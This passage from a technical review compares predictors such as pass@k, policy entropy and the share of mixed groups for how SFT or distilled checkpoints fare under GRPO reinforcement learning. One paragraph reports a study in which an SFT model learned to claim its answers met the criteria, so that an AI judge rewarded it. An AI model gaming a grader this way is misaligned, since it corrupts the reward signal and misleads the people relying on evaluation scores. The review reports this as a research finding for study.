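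Cheng and colleagues chose the 8-epoch checkpoint using pass@k and response length. This slightly supports pass@k as a predictor of the reinforcement learning result, but they tested only three checkpoints.

*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) describes a case where entropy at the start of GRPO did not predict which agents would finish with a higher reward. It compares agents trained only on the actions in their SFT examples with agents that also learned to predict the environment's responses. The 4-billion-parameter versions had similar benchmark scores after SFT and began GRPO with similar reward and entropy. The agents trained on both finished with a higher reward, and their entropy kept rising late in training.

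Another option is to train a checkpoint briefly and measure how it responds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes running reinforcement learning with random rewards several times and using the average change in accuracy as a probe. The gain is a lower bound on what training without feedback about correctness could achieve, so a small gain does not prove that a checkpoint is unsuitable. A short run with real rewards is a more direct test, but Kang and colleagues warn that the fastest model to improve at first may not finish best.

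### Four measurements compared

The table compares the four measurements that teams can most easily take from a checkpoint's own responses:

| Measurement | Cost | What it detects | Where it succeeded | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A few checked attempts per problem | Average success rate | Nearly matched pass@64 on Qu's string task | Favored the worst Qwen checkpoint in Aphale and Liu's experiments |
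| pass@k at large k | Ideally at least 2k checked attempts per problem | Problems the model solves at least occasionally | Beat pass@1 in all four tests by Kang and colleagues | Barely differed between Aphale and Liu's Qwen checkpoints; did not always rank loss functions correctly for Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
| Policy entropy | A few responses per prompt, no checker | Uncertainty about the next token, useful or not | Tended to be higher in Qwen checkpoints that did better for Aphale and Liu | Large differences had no detectable effect on final pass@16 for Shen |
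| Share of mixed groups | One checked group per training prompt | Prompts that GRPO can learn from at the start | Slightly higher after SFT on diverse traces, which also gave better final results | Probably high in the Qwen checkpoint that later collapsed |

The measurements differ more in the computation they need than the table suggests. Sampling 256 attempts at each of 500 problems takes 128,000 responses per checkpoint. Sampling one group of eight on each of 500 training prompts takes 4,000, and those responses also give estimates of pass@1, pass@8 and entropy. Kang and colleagues mention that estimating large-k scores from smaller samples could save computation.

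The share of mixed groups measures GRPO's initial signal most directly, but it has the least supporting evidence. Its failure in the last row is also based on an estimate. Aphale and Liu's calculation implies that 81% of groups were mixed at the start, but it treats every problem as equally hard. Since the checkpoint's pass@10 was 70%, the true share for groups of eight on those problems must have been below 70%, though probably still ample.

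In mathematics, pass@k at a large k has best predicted which SFT checkpoints do well after reinforcement learning, provided that the problems are hard enough to keep it well below 100%. Held-out loss is a good first filter when the checkpoints were trained on the same dataset. The evidence for choosing a checkpoint by its entropy is much weaker.

### What a fair comparison would need

A better test would take all of these measurements, including held-out loss where it applies, from one collection of checkpoints. SFT length, data and loss function should vary independently across the checkpoints, so that a measurement can't appear predictive just because it correlates with SFT length. The collection should also include models like Qwen3-4B, for which the right prediction may be that the choice of checkpoint hardly matters.

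Researchers should fix k, the temperature and any cutoffs before they see the outcomes. They should measure each checkpoint on both the training prompts and a separate set of problems, then judge the final models on a third set. Measuring on the training prompts would catch cases like Qu's Gemma checkpoint, and judging the final models on new problems would remove the overlap in Kang and colleagues' tests.

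Every checkpoint would need several reinforcement learning runs. The main outcome would be the average score at a fixed step, including failed runs. Splitting the runs into halves, as Duan did, would show how much of the final ranking is reproducible. A correlation of 0.7 between a measurement and the result is excellent if the halves agree only moderately, but less impressive if they agree almost perfectly.

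The analysis should also report how much each measurement improves the prediction once pass@1 is known, and how many points a team would lose by using that measurement to choose a checkpoint instead of choosing the best one. Rank correlation penalizes swapping two nearly equal models about as much as swapping a good model with a failed one, though only the second mistake would matter to a developer.

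Such a test would take a lot of compute, but it is feasible. Runs in Kang and colleagues' setup took up to 960 GPU hours each, so 30 checkpoints with four such runs each would take at most about 115,000 GPU hours, roughly a ninth of what their project used. Repeating the test for code or tool use would be more useful than adding more mathematics models, because the sharpest disagreement so far is between their mathematics results and Aphale and Liu's code results.

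## When a higher-entropy starting model gave no better result

In several experiments, the starting model with higher entropy performed no better after reinforcement learning than the lower-entropy model, and sometimes worse. The clearest case compares SFT with on-policy distillation on geometry problems. Two later studies found that distillation does prepare a model better than SFT, but their measurements suggest that entropy is at most part of the reason.

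### How on-policy distillation keeps alternatives open

On-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities on text that the student itself wrote, usually by minimizing the reverse KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{student}}}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

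If the teacher gives two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the distillation loss is lowest when the student matches these probabilities, which gives an entropy of 0.611 nats. With SFT on a single trace, the loss is lowest at zero entropy. Distillation still does not guarantee high entropy, because reverse KL barely penalizes a student for dropping one of the teacher's options. Shen notes that entropy has collapsed under this loss in other settings.

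### Three starting models for geometry problems

Shen's student was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text, and the teacher was the 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. Distillation used all 2,101 training problems in Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams. For SFT, the teacher attempted each problem four times, and Shen kept the 1,083 correct solutions, which covered 807 problems. Shen trained one SFT model with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) and another without one, stopping the second early, after 100 steps.

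All three models then received closely matched GRPO training, with groups of five rollouts per problem. A full run of 786 steps, with eight problems per step, goes through the training set three times, so each problem gets about 15 rollouts, close to the 16 attempts in pass@16.

| Starting model | Entropy during GRPO | pass@16 before RL | pass@16 after RL | Best validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
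| Distillation | 0.10–0.16 early, 0.07–0.11 late | 74.4% | 73.4% | 53.6% |
| SFT, no system prompt | 0.015–0.04 | 72.4% | 73.5% | 53.1% |
| SFT, system prompt | 0.015–0.04 | 69.2% | 72.4% | 53.8% |

Before reinforcement learning, the SFT models scored higher on pass@1, but the distilled model scored higher from pass@4 onward. Only its 5.2-point lead at pass@16 is statistically supported, since the confidence interval for the 2.0-point lead includes zero. After reinforcement learning, the largest difference was 1.1 points, or about seven of the 601 test problems. The SFT models had caught up, and the distilled model had dropped by a point.

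Shen also tested all six models, before and after GRPO, on MathVista, a set of 1,000 questions about charts, diagrams and other images. Their pass@16 scores were between 88.5% and 89.7%, and distillation gave no detectable advantage.

The most serious weakness is that distillation covered 1,294 problems that SFT did not, all of which the teacher had failed four times. Those hard problems may have produced some of the distilled model's extra entropy, and Shen proposes testing this by repeating distillation on only the 807 shared problems. Whatever its cause, the extra entropy brought no visible benefit.

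The distillation and SFT runs also used slightly different software. Without independent training seeds, a lasting benefit of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

The SFT models were also well chosen. Training the version without a system prompt for 200 steps instead of 100 lowered its MathVista accuracy from 70.7% to 59.1%, below the original model's 68.6%. Comparing against the overtrained 200-step checkpoint might have made distillation look much better.

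### Larger experiments that favor distillation

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, reached the opposite conclusion with far more data. They prepared Qwen3-8B and its vision-language counterpart, Qwen3-VL-8B, with distillation on 100,000 prompts or with SFT on a teacher's solutions, then trained them on 16,000 to 17,000 problems. The table shows average accuracy over eight text benchmarks or twenty vision-language ones. The researchers measured entropy only at words from a fixed list associated with reasoning:

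| Setting | Preparation | Entropy | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 0.97 | 36.5% | 51.9% |
| | SFT | 0.24 | 37.8% | 47.5% |
| | Distillation, reverse KL | 1.05 | 37.0% | 59.2% |
| Vision-language | None | 0.62 | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| | SFT | 0.21 | 52.9% | 61.3% |
| | Distillation, reverse KL | 0.63 | 60.7% | 63.0% |
| | Distillation, forward KL | 0.95 | 60.2% | 64.9% |

In the text setting, distillation beat SFT by 11.7 points, a difference too large for Shen to have missed. With images, distillation with reverse KL, the loss Shen used, beat SFT by only 1.7 points. Shen's results are compatible with a benefit of that size.

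Entropy could explain why SFT did worst in the text setting, but not why distillation beat no preparation. Those two starting models had similar entropy, almost the same pass@64 on the training prompts (80.0% and 80.4%) and nearly equal shares of mixed groups (54.4% and 53.5%), yet they finished 7.3 points apart. Dong and colleagues suggest that the distilled model had moved closer to the teacher's probabilities for the less likely tokens as well as the top one, which would give reinforcement learning better alternatives to select from.

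The comparison between the two KL losses better supports entropy as a predictor of the final score. Forward KL weights the differences between teacher and student by the teacher's probabilities, so it penalizes the student more heavily for neglecting an option the teacher uses. For example, if the teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01, forward KL is 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64. The forward-KL model had higher entropy and a better final score than the reverse-KL model, though both had a pass@64 of 92.7%. It was also closer to the teacher, so this comparison can't separate the effect of entropy from that of the quality of the alternatives.

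The final score also depended on who wrote the responses the student trained on. When the student matched the teacher's probabilities on responses the teacher wrote, the score fell to 61.9% with reverse KL and 59.2% with forward KL. Dong and colleagues stopped each run when it became unstable, so run length may explain some of the differences in all these comparisons.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using health and science questions where another model scores each answer against a list of criteria. Distillation again gave better final results than SFT, and the distilled models had higher entropy. To see whether entropy was responsible, the researchers sampled the teacher's SFT responses at a higher temperature, which raised the SFT model's entropy. The reward after reinforcement learning was nearly the same for the two SFT versions (0.709 and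 0.711), compared with 0.776 after distillation.

In one of Wang, Shi and colleagues' science experiments, SFT caused harm unrelated to exploration. The SFT model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, and the judge rewarded it for this. Keyword matching flagged such claims in 75.2% of its responses, compared with 1.7% for the distilled model. When the judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions to ignore the claims, the SFT model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The researchers suspect that the model learned to make these claims from the teacher's responses.

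### More concentrated models from pre-training

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, changed entropy much earlier, while the model was first learning to predict text. They multiplied the usual cross-entropy loss on each token by a weight that depends on the probability $p$ the model gives it:

$$w = p^{\,1-(1-p)^{\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 0$ the weight is 1, which is ordinary training. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the weight is 1.14 at $\beta = -0.25$ and 0.82 at $\beta = 0.5$. Training with the negative $\beta$ raises the correct token's probability more strongly and concentrates the model's probabilities on fewer tokens, while the positive $\beta$ leaves them flatter.

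They trained models of three sizes on 600 billion tokens, then gave each 1,000 steps of GRPO on mathematics. Scores are averages over six benchmarks:

| Parameters | Pre-training | Accuracy, step 100 | Accuracy, step 1,000 | pass@64, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Concentrated | 14.0% | 21.3% | 50.4% |
| | Ordinary | 13.9% | 20.5% | 51.0% |
| | Flatter | 13.9% | 21.4% | 50.1% |
| 10 billion | Concentrated | 8.1% | 16.2% | 50.8% |
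| | Ordinary | 8.4% | 14.4% | 47.5% |
| | Flatter | 8.7% | 14.5% | 49.6% |
| 20 billion | Concentrated | 23.7% | 36.1% | 67.5% |
| | Ordinary | 25.6% | 34.8% | 65.6% |
| | Flatter | 22.0% | 32.4% | 68.0% |

The two larger models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the 10-billion-parameter model can score below the 4-billion one.

Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that concentrated models explore better. The accuracy figures support this at the two larger model sizes, where the concentrated model was slightly behind the ordinarily trained model at step 100 and ahead at step 1,000. That makes it less likely that the concentrated model simply began with higher accuracy. At the smallest size, the concentrated and flatter models tied.

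Pass@64 gives no clear ranking. The flatter model had the highest score at the largest size, but these scores are noisy. For example, with ordinary training, the 20-billion-parameter model's pass@64 fell from 67.1% to 64.5% between steps 600 and 800 and then partly recovered.

The flatter models' entropy also collapsed early in reinforcement learning, and their responses became much shorter at the same time. *DeReason* (2026) describes a similar reversal. Its base model began reinforcement learning with an entropy of about 2.0, and its SFT model with about 0.30, but the base model's entropy fell steeply within 20 steps and eventually dropped below the SFT model's. Starting entropy can therefore poorly predict how much a model will explore over the whole run.

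The results show that a higher-entropy model is not necessarily a better starting point. They are weaker evidence that lower entropy itself helps, because changing the loss throughout pre-training can also change what a model learns.

### AceReason-Nemotron 1.1

Score differences between SFT models can shrink during reinforcement learning. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, which did not focus on entropy, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained several SFT versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on progressively larger datasets. Two of them began reinforcement learning 6.6 points apart on AIME 2024 and finished 1.6 points apart. Their gap on code fell from 5.5 points to 1.6, although reinforcement learning used only math problems.

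Reinforcement learning reduced the stronger SFT model's advantage, but the model still finished ahead. On AIME 2025, it also kept a substantial lead over a model that started from DeepSeek's own SFT version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The same researchers tested how much sampling temperature matters for a single SFT model. They measured entropy after applying the temperature:

| Training temperature | Entropy at start | Entropy later | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
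|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.15 | below 0.2 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 67.6% | 56.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 65.3% | 56.7% |

The run that started with the most entropy, at a temperature of 1.0, did not finish best. Its early rewards were 3–4% lower than those of the run at 0.85, and its entropy then fell. Liu, Yang and colleagues think the low rewards pushed the model toward the answers it already favored. As a rule of thumb, they suggest choosing a temperature that keeps the temperature-adjusted entropy near 0.3.

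AIME 2024 scores at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.85 differ by 3.0 points, well above the evaluation noise (a standard deviation of about 0.7). However, the table appears to show one training run per temperature, so the exact target is less certain than the finding that both low and high temperatures can hurt.

### Was there room for a better result?

If a test leaves no room for improvement, every starting model will finish with about the same score. This could explain Shen's MathVista result. Some of its questions are multiple-choice, and a model that guesses among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts.

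The case is less clear for Geometry3K. Specialized methods had reached 53.2% to 54.7% with the same student, close to Shen's final accuracies, so this model may have little left to gain from this kind of training. But pass@16 was only about 73%, so the limit could lie in the model, for example in its ability to read the diagrams, rather than in the test.

Saturation may explain why Qwen3-4B reached similar final scores after different kinds of SFT in Kang and colleagues' experiments, but only if the model was already near the best score GRPO could give it. Saturation can't explain the pre-training results, where accuracy never exceeded 37% and the higher-entropy model still did worse at the largest size.

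### Variety among wrong answers

High entropy is of little use if most of it comes from implausible tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for tokens outside the model's 100 most likely choices. After reinforcement learning, the penalized models beat ordinarily trained ones at all three sizes, by 0.8, 2.1 and 1.2 points. Rewarding the 100 most likely alternatives gave mixed results: +0.7, +0.4 and −0.7 points. Penalizing unlikely tokens was more reliable than rewarding likely ones, though many of the 100 alternatives would also be wrong.

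Sampling from the teacher at a higher temperature likewise raised entropy without improving the reward. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* also warns that measures based on the spread of a model's outputs work poorly when pass@1 is low.

Noise does not fully explain Shen's result. Before GRPO, the model with the most entropy also had the highest pass@16, so some of its variety probably led to correct answers. But even if GRPO had turned all of this extra coverage into lasting improvement, it would have affected only two to five problems in every hundred.

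### What temperature can make up for

A low-entropy checkpoint might catch up if developers raise the sampling temperature during reinforcement learning. The NVIDIA experiment partly supports this. The same SFT model explored too little at a temperature of 0.6 and did much better at 0.85.

This explanation does not fit Shen's experiment, in which the distilled and SFT models finished with similar scores even though their entropies stayed well apart throughout GRPO.

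Temperature may still distort comparisons between starting models. If researchers use the same temperature for a concentrated model and a flatter one, one of them may be far from its best temperature. A fair test would tune the temperature separately for each.

Even a well-chosen temperature may not work for a whole run. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) found that raising the temperature did not prevent entropy collapse under ordinary GRPO. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) notes that the best temperature early in training may not be the best later, and proposes sampling each prompt at several temperatures. Changing the temperature also doesn't change how the model ranks tokens, so it can't make a good but unlikely token more likely than a bad one the model ranks higher.

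### How little entropy can be enough

A low-entropy model can still produce mixed groups if its few uncertain choices affect the answer. Shen's SFT models had low entropy but averaged between three and four different final answers in 16 attempts.

Their scores also put a lower limit on the share of mixed groups. For groups of five, every success rate $p$ satisfies

$$1-p^5-(1-p)^5 \;\ge\; \tfrac{5}{3}\Big[\big(1-(1-p)^4\big)-p\Big]$$

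Averaged over problems, the left side is the share of mixed groups, and the bracket is pass@4 minus pass@1. The SFT model without a system prompt had a pass@4 of 59.1% and a pass@1 of 43.5%, so at least 26% of its groups would be mixed, compared with at least 24% for the other SFT model. Shen measured these scores on test problems at a temperature of 0.8, so the share during training may have differed, but both models probably had plenty of mixed groups to learn from.

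This is the most convincing explanation for Shen's result, but it does not provide a safe minimum for entropy. In the experiments by Liu, Liu and colleagues, the overtrained EvoLM-4B checkpoint responded poorly to reinforcement learning, and its entropy of 0.024 nats was within the range of Shen's SFT models.

Low entropy is likely to matter more when successes are rare. *POPE* argues that on hard problems a collapsed model mostly repeats the same failed attempt with small changes and seldom finds the unusual solution that works. Experiments by Dong and colleagues fit this idea. Without preparation, their text model solved 18% of the reinforcement learning prompts on a single attempt, and the low-entropy SFT version ended reinforcement learning 4.4 points behind it. Their vision-language model solved 40%, and its SFT version ended only 0.4 points behind, despite starting 5.9 points lower.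 But the two settings also differ in models, data and benchmarks, so this comparison is only suggestive.
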